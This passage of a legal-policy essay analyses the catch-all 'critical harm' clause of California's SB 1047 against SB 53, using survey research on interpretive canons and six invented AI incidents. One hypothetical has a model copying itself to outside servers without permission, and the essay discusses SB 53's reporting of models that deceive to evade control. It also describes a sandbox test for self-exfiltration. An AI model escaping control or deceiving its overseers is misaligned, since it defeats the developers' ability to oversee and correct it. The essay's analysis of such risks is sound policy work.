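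Only 35% of the drafters interviewed knew *ejusdem generis* by name, and only 15% knew *noscitur a sociis*. Several said things like "we don't know any Latin" when asked about another rule by its Latin name. But when asked in plain English whether the terms in a statutory list relate to one another, 71% (97 people) said they always or often do, and only two people said rarely or never. Gluck and Bressman concluded that judges had guessed correctly how drafters write, even though the drafters were not following the judges' rule.

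The 71% figure supports *ejusdem generis* less than it appears to, because a drafter can believe that the items in a list belong together and still expect the general words at the end to cover much more. Gluck and Bressman acknowledge in a footnote that their question was broader than the legal rule. They had considered showing respondents an example of statutory language, but colleagues and students who tested it said it felt like a law school exam. Sixteen of the 137 respondents gave none of the standard answers, mostly because they did not know or did not understand the question.

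The sample probably also makes drafters look better informed than they are. Congress had about 650 committee and drafting-office lawyers at the time, and those who volunteered may have been unusually interested in the subject. As far as Gluck and Bressman could tell from incomplete records, the volunteers were also older than their colleagues and had gone to higher-ranked law schools.

### Why drafters add words

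A third of the staff said that naming some things always or often excludes the rest. Most of the others said they signal when they want a list to stay open, usually with the word "including" or a catch-all term. This suggests that drafters add catch-all clauses deliberately, to cover things they have not named, but it does not show how different those things can be from the listed items.

Drafters also repeat themselves on purpose. Although 62% of the staff knew by name the rule against surplusage, which assumes that every word has a separate function, 18% said it rarely applies to what they write and another 45% said it only sometimes does. Some explained that they add overlapping terms to "capture the universe". Others gave political reasons, such as "that senator, that constituent, that lobbyist wants to see that word". In one case, drafters wrote a statute to cover "medical service providers"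 and then had to add hospitals by name to satisfy interested groups. A court applying the rule might conclude that hospitals were not medical service providers, the opposite of what the drafters meant.

This evidence counts against Justice Breyer's argument in *Begay*, the drunk-driving case, that a catch-all clause covering every dangerous crime would have made the listed examples unnecessary. Legislators may list examples because their supporters worry about those dangers. SB 1047's drafters could likewise have named biological weapons and cyberattacks for emphasis, even if they expected the catch-all clause to cover any sufficiently severe harm.

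The survey is less damaging to the developer's argument about the extortionist who uses a model's general advice to attack a dam. The staff described adding words to make sure that a statute covered something, but the requirement of "precise instructions" in SB 1047's cyberattack item excludes some attacks. Drafters would not add a restriction to reassure a lobbyist that the statute covers more, so a court would still have good reason to think that the Legislature wanted the restriction to matter.

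Some defenses of the rule against surplusage do not depend on how drafters usually write. Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner argued that legislators know about the rule and that enforcing it encourages them to draft more carefully. Gluck and Bressman found that staff knew about the rule but often disregarded it. But an overwhelming number said they would draft differently if courts applied the interpretive rules more predictably.

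### How lay readers treat a list

Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, analyzed online survey answers from 4,430 Americans. They asked some participants to imagine a law that refers to "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages" and to choose whether "other beverages" meant only alcoholic drinks or also included non-alcoholic ones, such as orange juice. Seventy percent chose only alcoholic drinks. When the same words appeared in a company's rule for its employees, 62% did, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

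Each of these percentages comes from only about 67 people. About 1,480 participants saw the legal versions of 22 questions in random order, but the main results use only the first question each person answered, to keep one question from influencing the next. A separate group of 122 law students just beginning a course on legislation also narrowed the phrase more often than chance would predict. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two examples of *ejusdem generis* and describe the work as a first step.

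The drinks question also leaves out the hardest part of applying the rule, because participants can see from the answer choices which shared feature to consider. All four listed drinks are spirits as well as alcoholic. If the researchers had asked about beer, participants would have had to choose between those two features, much as Gorsuch and Kavanaugh did in *Purdue*. Ziemnick (2025) writes in *The Association Game* that finding a common theme is difficult for anyone applying these rules, and that some scholars think judges can use the choice to bring in their own policy preferences. Ziemnick proposes that interpreters identify the association clearly, which would at least let readers see what a judge had chosen.

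Context made a large difference in a related question based on a Supreme Court case about a fisherman accused of getting rid of undersized fish. Sixty-two percent of participants thought that a law on "records, documents, or tangible objects" covered only objects similar to records or documents, which would exclude a fish. When the law instead concerned erasing writing from those things, 78% gave the narrow answer. The words "public safety and security" might similarly lead readers of SB 1047 to a narrower reading, although they suggest a much broader category than writing does.

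One question quoted a law under which "motor vehicle" was to "include" automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles. Lawyers generally treat a list after "include" as incomplete, and the congressional staff used the word that way, but most lay readers of the legal version thought the list was complete. Lay readers might therefore have thought the list in Massachusetts S.37 was complete too, even though it follows the word "including".

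The remaining result is less favorable to closed lists, because it suggests that many people extend even a list with no catch-all clause to things that seem to raise the same problem. When a law said that nobody could enter a restaurant "with dogs or cats", only 52% of participants thought that it did not apply to someone with a pet rabbit. For a company rule, the figure was 36%. SB 53 leaves less room for such readings, because its definition uses the word "means" and the companies it covers have lawyers to interpret it.

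### What happens when someone explains the rule

Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, doubts that experiments of this kind can show that a canon is reliable. People may narrow a phrase when they see it almost alone, but the context of a real statute often supports a broader reading. Chen also asks why a court would need the canon if it could commission a survey of how ordinary people understand the disputed words.

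Chen instead tested whether learning about a canon changes how people read, in a study of about 1,500 American adults. In one scenario, a state had raised a tax on "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware", wording that came from a 1941 California case, and participants decided whether the increase applied to paper napkins. One group received no guidance, a second was told to give the words their ordinary meaning, and a third received that instruction plus a plain-English explanation of *ejusdem generis*. The explanation used the example of a customer who orders "a coke, a lemon tea, or some other beverage" and does not mean alcohol.

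Of the participants who received only the ordinary-meaning instruction, 39% said that the tax applied to napkins, compared with 51% of those who also read the explanation. Explaining a rule that normally narrows general words therefore made people read them more broadly. Among participants with no guidance, 48% included napkins, which was not significantly different from the 51%. The explanation also had no clear effect when the same list appeared in a shop's notice about prices.

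Whether the participants misapplied the rule depends on which shared feature they had in mind. Trays, glasses and dishes are reusable and paper napkins are not, so Chen says the change was arguably in the wrong direction. But people put all four on the table for a meal. The experiment did not establish which resemblance participants noticed, and it used only one list. Still, it gives developers a reason to doubt that knowing the rule would lead their staff to agree about something like the hospital malfunction.

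### Llewellyn's opposing canons

In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point". He listed pairs of them to show that a judge could cite authority for either result. He paired *ejusdem generis* with the replies that general words must have something to apply to and that the rule is only an aid to finding the legislature's meaning. In a dispute over SB 1047, the developer could have cited the rule and the state could have cited the replies. If judges choose between opposing canons for reasons they do not state, knowing the canons does little to help a developer predict the outcome.

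Judges cite the rule often, but that does not rebut this complaint. Wexler found 114 Supreme Court results for the phrase *ejusdem generis* in a legal database, and Hartnett (2025) shows that the justices relied on interpretive canons in a wide range of cases in the term that produced *Fischer* and *Purdue*. Such counts do not distinguish judges who use the rule consistently from those who use it only when it suits a preferred result. Gluck and Bressman call the federal courts "notoriously inconsistent" in applying canons.

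Gluck and the former judge Richard Posner later surveyed 42 federal appeals judges and reached a similarly skeptical conclusion, writing that canons about language in particular seemed to be "window-dressing". Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, quotes that judgment and tests it on 180 real disputes. In each, a judge had claimed to follow a text's plain meaning and relied on one canon over another. Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people how they would read the disputed words.

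In a typical case, the two canons supported opposing readings, and about three-quarters of participants chose the same one. The courts had chosen the majority's reading in about four out of five cases. Lawyers whom Martínez paid for accurate predictions identified that reading about as often as the courts did, and so did leading AI models. Usually one canon fits the words better and judges tend to pick it, even if opposing canons exist on almost every point, as Llewellyn said.

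This is the best evidence that a developer's lawyers could predict how a court would read an unfamiliar clause, but it probably overstates how well they would do with "comparable severity". Martínez selected cases in which the judge thought the meaning was plain, whereas a court might well find SB 1047's clause ambiguous. The overall figures also combine disputes about different canons, so they don't measure how often readers and judges agree about *ejusdem generis*. The justices themselves disagreed in *Fischer* and *Purdue*.

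### From Congress and tableware to a state AI bill

Congressional staff are only a rough guide to how state drafters work. In California, lawyers in the Legislature's drafting office prepare the text of bills, often from proposals by outside sponsors. Their closest counterparts in Gluck and Bressman's survey are the 28 people from Congress's professional drafting offices. California's drafters may also know the interpretive rules better than the average congressional lawyer, because the state's codes contain several of them in plain English. If so, a court could somewhat more reasonably assume that they wrote SB 1047's catch-all clause with those rules in mind, but nobody appears to have asked them.

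The congressional staff considered legislative history the most useful guide to a statute after the text itself. If California's drafters agree, they might expect a judge who is unsure about the catch-all clause to consult SB 1047's committee analyses, but those analyses barely mention it.

More importantly, the experiments differ from the AI bills in that "other beverages" and "other tableware" do not specify how an unlisted thing has to resemble the listed ones, and neither list contains a number. SB 1047 makes severity the basis for comparison and gives a dollar figure, which might lead readers to compare the size of harms and ignore their causes. Or they might assume, as Judge Nalbandian did with "similar in gravity", that the listed harms still limit what kind of harm counts. The drinks and napkins results do not favor either reading.

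Researchers could test this by showing people SB 1047's list with and without the words "of comparable severity" and asking whether it covers a hospital malfunction that kills hundreds of patients. If many more people said yes when the list included those words, that would support the severity-only reading as a matter of ordinary meaning. Another version could leave out the $500 million figure to see whether a number for property damage affects how people judge a harm consisting of deaths.

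## Testing the clause on six possible incidents

The two readings of SB 1047's catch-all clause differ mainly over large but unusual harms. The six invented incidents below test both readings and SB 53's closed list. In each, the model's training cost is high enough for SB 1047 to cover it, and the developer's revenue exceeds SB 53's threshold.

- A trading agent misreads a corrupted price feed and sells bonds far below their value for twenty minutes. Pension funds and other investors lose $2 billion, but there is no crime or cyberattack.
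- Someone uses a model to make a false photograph of officials burning ballots. It gets 40 million views in the two days before a statewide election.
- People use a model to make sexual images of 5,000 real children. In a second version, they use it to imitate relatives' voices and trick 40,000 people out of $600 million.
- A model copies itself to 200 outside servers without permission. Engineers delete the copies nine days later and find no measurable damage.
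- A model gives an engineer at a chemical plant wrong advice about venting a tank. The release kills 40 people and causes $450 million of damage.
- A model helps a group build truck bombs from conventional explosives, and the bombs kill 300 people.

A lawyer would start with the listed harms and the exclusions, because an excluded harm cannot count under the catch-all clause either. The table gives the most likely results. "Arguable" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

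| Incident | (A) to (C) and exclusions | Catch-all clause, severity-only | Catch-all clause, severity-and-kind | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading losses | Not a listed harm | Arguable | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Election image | Not a listed harm | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | Not a listed harm if people direct the model | Arguable | Probably not covered | Not covered |
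| Voice-clone fraud | Not a listed harm if people direct the model | Arguable | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Escaped model | No harm yet | Not covered | Not covered | No harm yet, but the risk may count |
| Chemical release | Probably not a listed harm | Probably covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Bombing | Not a listed harm, and excluded if the model gave only public information | Covered unless excluded | Probably covered unless excluded | Not covered |

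### Trading losses of $2 billion

The losses are four times the $500 million figure, but item (C) requires conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Even deliberate market manipulation might not qualify, because item (C) refers to crimes in the Penal Code, and California's main ban on it is in the Corporations Code. The state would have to describe the scheme as theft or some other Penal Code offense.

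On a severity-only reading, the state and the developer would argue over whether the losses harmed "public safety and security". The state would have a better case if pension funds had to suspend payments to retirees than if one hedge fund lost everything. The developer could point out that whoever bought the bonds cheaply gained roughly what the sellers lost. But theft also moves money from one person to another, and (C) covers it. A court that also required the harm to be similar in kind to the listed harms would probably look for a crime or a physical danger and find neither.

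SB 53 does not exclude the incident merely because the losses are financial. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the July 2025 draft counted damage to "rights in money or property". The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), no longer mentions money but defines property to include intangible property, which probably covers bonds and bank balances. The obstacle is that the agent did nothing on the law's list. If it had disabled its user's loss limit to keep trading, the state could argue that it had evaded control.

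A developer could test for this failure by running the agent in a simulated market, corrupting the prices and checking whether it stops. Trading firms have their own reasons to want such a test, since a software error in 2012 cost one of them, Knight Capital, more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. But the developer could not learn from the simulation whether SB 1047 required the test.

### A false image before an election

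The online critic who expected California's supreme court to interpret SB 1047 in a politically convenient way described this kind of incident. In the example, Governor Newsom sees a fake image on the social network X, calls it a threat to democracy and tells the attorney general to shut down Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A defender of the bill answered that its definition was very specific: weapons of mass destruction, $500 million in damage or mass casualties. This answer left out the catch-all clause. The critic then quoted the clause's words about grave harms to public safety and security, but not its requirement of comparable severity.

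Applying the complete text, a court would probably do what the defender predicted. The photograph's views can't be counted as casualties, and nobody could show how many votes it changed. "Security" might include the security of elections, so a reading based only on severity does not quite rule the claim out. But a judge would have no sensible way to compare a possible effect on an election with a mass-casualty attack.

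The Legislature also dealt with election deepfakes separately. Fortune (2024) reported that one new bill required large platforms to block materially deceptive election content, and that a second extended the period covered by an existing law from 60 days before an election to 120. A court would doubt that legislators had also covered election deepfakes in SB 1047 without mentioning them. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the second bill on free-speech grounds, and a judge interpreting SB 1047 would want to avoid the same problem.

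When defenders offered to bet on what courts would do, the critic proposed a bet on official "best practices" guidance instead. The critic expected most of the effect to come from this guidance, which would mention misinformation or deceptive images and push developers to censor their models. Someone replied that predicting non-binding guidance was a much weaker claim than saying a judge would hold a company liable.

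The text gives this second prediction more support. The catch-all clause in the bill that the California Legislature passed would have let officials describe misinformation as a critical harm in their yearly guidance to developers without first persuading a judge. But a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the guidance. The bill reserved seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity, so guidance about election images was possible but unlikely.

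Before release, a developer could test whether a model will make a realistic picture of a named official committing a crime, but not whether the picture would change an election, because that depends on the voters and on what else is in the news.

### Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices

In a separate online discussion in 2024, someone asked why sexual deepfakes and voice-clone fraud would not count as critical harms. They suggested that a jury might value the harm to thousands of children at $500 million, which would be $100,000 each for 5,000 children. That amount is plausible, since federal law already lets some victims of child sexual abuse images claim a fixed $150,000. But SB 1047 refers to "damage", which may differ from the damages a jury awards, and the bill does not specify whether damage includes emotional harm.

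One defender replied that emotional harm could never be enough, because the $500 million had to come from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model's unsupervised conduct. Another commenter pointed out that this ignored the catch-all clause. The defender also read (C) too narrowly, because although the model's conduct must result in death, great bodily injury or damage to or loss of property, the text does not clearly require the whole $500 million to come from those results.

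The questioner described an automated system that makes sexual deepfakes, emails the victims to demand money and publishes the images if they refuse. If such a system ran with little supervision, its conduct would amount to extortion, and victims who paid would lose property. The state could then argue that emotional harm counted toward the $500 million. The bill might therefore cover some deepfakes, as the questioner thought, but the best argument for covering them does not depend on the catch-all clause.

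People direct the model in the incidents in the table, so (C) does not apply. The fraud is easier to measure than the deepfakes, because average losses of $15,000 across 40,000 people total $600 million. On a severity-only reading, the state could argue that exploiting thousands of children, or defrauding tens of thousands of people, is a grave harm to public safety. The surplusage argument would be a serious obstacle in both cases, because the Legislature restricted (C) to models acting with limited human oversight and the state would be using the catch-all clause to get around that restriction. A court that required likeness in kind might accept that these crimes are like the listed harms and still rule for the developer for this reason.

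A defender offered to bet at 2:1 odds that the courts would not treat deepfaked sexual images of children as comparable to the listed harms. If that meant risking $2 to win $1, the bet makes sense for anyone more than two-thirds sure. The text justifies at least that much confidence, but another defender went too far in treating the opposite result as almost unimaginable.

The defenders also relied on the exclusion for publicly accessible information, because ordinary people could already use small image generators. SB 1047 counts information from any source other than a covered model, so a small model's output could qualify. The questioner answered that a deepfake of a particular person is not available anywhere until someone makes it. The wording supports the questioner, since the exclusion depends on access to the information, not to a tool that could produce it. But the state would have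 to show that the covered model materially enabled the harm, which would be difficult if free tools made equally convincing images.

SB 53 would not cover either crime if people directed the model, and the $600 million fraud is also below its $1 billion threshold. An automated extortion scheme is a closer case, because SB 53 counts "serious injury" to more than 50 people but uses the narrower phrase "bodily injury" to define critical safety incidents. The state could argue that the difference was deliberate and that severe psychological harm counts as serious injury. It would also have to show that emails to thousands of victims were a single incident.

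Developers could test for both kinds of misuse by asking a model for sexual images of minors, or for an imitation of a private person's voice, and recording how often it complies. They would have good reasons to do so even without SB 1047. Fortune noted that a California law Newsom signed in 2019 lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them.

### Whether a court that called bees fish would stretch the clause

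One participant in the deepfake discussion answered the defenders with a case about bumble bees. California's endangered species law protects any "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant" in serious danger of extinction. Another section of the state code defines "fish" to include invertebrates. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), farm groups relied on *noscitur a sociis* to argue that the definition covered only aquatic invertebrates. The California Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the state could consider four bee species for protection.

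The court gave two main reasons for not applying the canon. It had a duty to construe the law liberally, and legislators had already accepted the listing of a land snail that could qualify only as a "fish". The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Bee May Be A Fish (At Least in California)*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, disagreed, arguing that most interpreters would take the definition to refer to animals that live in water.

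A defender of SB 1047 replied that the statute in that case expressly included invertebrates, so the court was following the text. That is a good answer to the suggestion that California courts ignore what laws say. The case still helps the state a little, because SB 1047 also required liberal construction and the opinion cites *Moore v. California State Board of Accountancy*, a 1992 decision in which the California Supreme Court declined to apply *ejusdem generis* where it would defeat the Legislature's intent.

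But the court in the bee case also had a long record of agencies treating invertebrates as fish, which legislators knew about when they passed the endangered species law. The state would have no comparable history connecting sexual deepfakes with critical harm. The state supreme court declined to review the bee decision, and Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye wrote that the denial neither endorsed nor rejected the lower court's analysis.

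### A model that escapes and does no damage

The escaped model does not satisfy the catch-all clause on either reading, because it has not harmed anyone. The state would have had a stronger argument under the earlier wording, which referred to "threats" until the Legislature changed the word to "harms" in June 2024.

SB 1047 might still have required the developer to report the escape. Its reportable safety incidents included the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The breadth of the catch-all clause matters here even though no harm has happened, because an increased risk of critical harm is easier to show if more harms count as critical.

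SB 53 defines catastrophic risk rather than catastrophic harm, and the incidents it lists include a model evading control. The escape could so be evidence of a catastrophic risk if a later escape might foreseeably kill more than 50 people. Large developers must also assess the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

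SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than this duty to assess risks. The escape is not reportable as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. Deception by the model is reportable if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. If the model copied itself openly, the developer might not have to report the escape.

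Developers can test for this by putting a model in an isolated network with poorly protected passwords and seeing whether it tries to copy itself elsewhere. They would not need the catch-all clause to know the test was relevant, because legislators named escape in SB 1047 and evasion in SB 53.

### A chemical accident close to the thresholds

The accident at the plant was not a chemical weapon attack, since nobody meant to hurt anyone. Item (C) does not fit well either, because an engineer reviewed the model's advice and carried it out. It might have applied if the plant had let the model operate the vents and the same mistake by a person would have been gross negligence.

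The $450 million in damage is below the dollar threshold, but that does not matter if 40 deaths count as "mass casualties". The state might also try to add the deaths and the damage together. The listed harms do not provide for this, but a comparison of overall severity might allow it. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023. At that rate, 40 deaths equal $528 million, and the whole accident $978 million. A judge might well refuse to put a price on life, but the calculation supports the view that the accident is about as severe as the least costly of the listed harms.

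The developer would reply that a court should not use the catch-all clause to lower a figure the Legislature had chosen. That reply would be strong for a cyberattack that caused $450 million of damage and no casualties, but it is weaker for an industrial accident, because the Legislature did not set a figure for such accidents. On a severity-and-kind reading, the result would depend, as with the hospital malfunction, on whether the court required wrongdoing.

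The exclusion for public information would probably not help the developer if the wrong advice was the model's own, but it might if the model had repeated an error from a widely available manual. SB 53 would not cover the accident, even if another 11 serious injuries brought the total above 50, because giving bad advice is not on its list.

This is the hardest of the six incidents to test for in advance. A developer could ask chemical engineers to check a model's answers about venting tanks, but the same kind of mistake could happen with dams, aircraft, medicines or electrical equipment. A more general test would measure how often the model answers dangerous questions confidently but incorrectly. That would show how prone the model is to such mistakes, but not which one might kill dozens of people.

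### A bombing with conventional explosives

The weapons item does not cover the bombing, because a chemical weapon ordinarily means one that poisons people. Items (B) and (C) do not apply either, since there was no cyberattack and people directed the attack. But 300 deaths are clearly comparable to mass casualties, and a bombing resembles the listed harms in its hostile purpose and criminality. On either reading, the catch-all clause would probably cover both the bombing and the drone attack on a stadium.

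The developer's best defense would be the exclusion for publicly accessible information. The questioner who thought a new deepfake fell outside this exclusion thought bomb-making advice fell within it, because a model that combines existing sources adds no new information. If the model only repeated what an ordinary person could easily find, the bombing would not be a critical harm, regardless of how many people died.

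Suppose instead that the group exchanged 400 messages with the model over six weeks and got help each time something went wrong. Advice about this group's particular mistakes would not be public, even though the chemistry might be. The state could also stress that the information must be reasonably accessible to an "ordinary person", who may not be able to find and combine scattered technical sources. A court would probably accept that argument if the evidence showed that the group had failed without the model and succeeded with it.

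A developer could investigate this before release by giving novices harmless tasks that specialists have chosen to measure the same skills, then comparing those who use the model with those who use only a search engine. A laboratory that already runs such trials for chemical weapons could add conventional explosives fairly cheaply. SB 53 would not require it to, because a bombing that people direct is not on its closed list.

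### Four ways to rewrite the clause

A legislature that wanted to keep a catch-all clause could make it clearer with any of the four redrafts below, which leave the listed harms and exclusions unchanged.

- Numeric floor: other grave harms to public safety and security that kill at least 50 people or cause at least $500 million of damage.
- Express breadth: the existing clause, with the words "whether or not similar in kind" added.
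- Named examples: any grave harm to public safety and security of comparable severity, including an attack with conventional explosives or an industrial accident.
- Advance rulemaking: the existing clause, limited to harms that the Government Operations Agency has named by regulation before the model's release.

| Incident | Numeric floor | Express breadth | Named examples | Advance rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
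| Trading losses | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not covered | Only if named |
| Election image | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Only if named, and the regulation would probably be invalid |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | Probably not covered | Arguable | Probably not covered | Only if named |
| Voice-clone fraud | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not covered | Only if named |
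| Escaped model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chemical release | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Only if named |
| Bombing | Probably covered unless excluded | Covered unless excluded | Covered unless excluded | Only if named, unless excluded |

The numeric floor would be the clearest test of severity for developers. It would also exclude the chemical release, which falls short by ten deaths and $50 million, although few people would think that accident much less serious than one that killed 50. Counting serious injuries along with deaths, as SB 53 does, would reduce the problem. The floor might also clarify the listed harms, because a court could use it to help interpret "mass casualties."

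A number would not settle what kinds of harm count. It could even lead a court to read the clause more narrowly, because the redraft drops the words "comparable severity", the state's best evidence that only severity matters. Without them, the court would have more reason to apply *ejusdem generis* in the usual way.

Drafters who want to avoid that result can override the canon in the text. *What Does It Mean to Be a “Truly Knowledgeable Drafter”?* quotes Scalia and Garner's warning that a drafter who adds a general term to a list without intending the usual limit "may be guilty of malpractice". A reader commenting on that post suggests writing "cats and dogs and similar and dissimilar pets" to avoid the limit.

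Adding "whether or not similar in kind" to SB 1047 would do the same. The developer responsible for the chemical advice could no longer argue that accidents are different in kind from attacks and crimes. The phrase would help less against the surplusage argument, because a court could still conclude that legislators had deliberately left out fraud directed by humans. It would also make the critics' fears more reasonable. The state could argue that an election image need not resemble a weapon or a cyberattack, and the developer would have to rely on the words "grave", "public safety and security" and "comparable severity".

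The third redraft puts the general term before the examples. *Almond Alliance v. Fish & Game Commission* (2022), a blog post on the bee decision, points out that federal law uses this order. Federal law protects "any member of the animal kingdom" and then gives examples, including invertebrates, so it covers bees without classing them as fish. That order weakens the case for *ejusdem generis*, but in *Arias*, the case on false compartments, the California Supreme Court still used the examples to limit the general words.

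Naming bombings and chemical releases as examples would end the argument over whether the clause covers those kinds of harm. A developer would know to test for explosives, although "industrial accident" would still cover a huge range of mistakes. Because both examples involve physical danger, they would also make it harder for the state to argue that the clause covers trading losses or fraud. A drafter worried about political misuse could expressly exclude election content, but the state could then argue that the exception implies the general words otherwise cover harms that are not physical.

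Advance rulemaking would suit developers best, because they could read the list of covered harms before testing a model. Unlike the attorney general's determination in Massachusetts S.37, a regulation would have to come before the harm. The Government Operations Agency could have used the procedure that SB 1047 gave it for updating the computing thresholds. The agency would probably have named conventional explosives early, but it might not have thought of a corrupted price feed until after the losses.

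Under this redraft, a politically motivated agency could also do more than it could with the guidance in the critic's proposed bet, because regulations bind developers and that guidance would not have. But an agency has to publish a proposed regulation and take comments, and California's Office of Administrative Law can reject one that goes beyond the statute. It did so in 1980, when the Fish and Game Commission tried to protect several butterflies under an earlier endangered species law. The office decided that the law, which named birds, mammals, fish, amphibians and reptiles, did not cover insects. The California Court of Appeal found that decision unpersuasive in the 2022 bee case.
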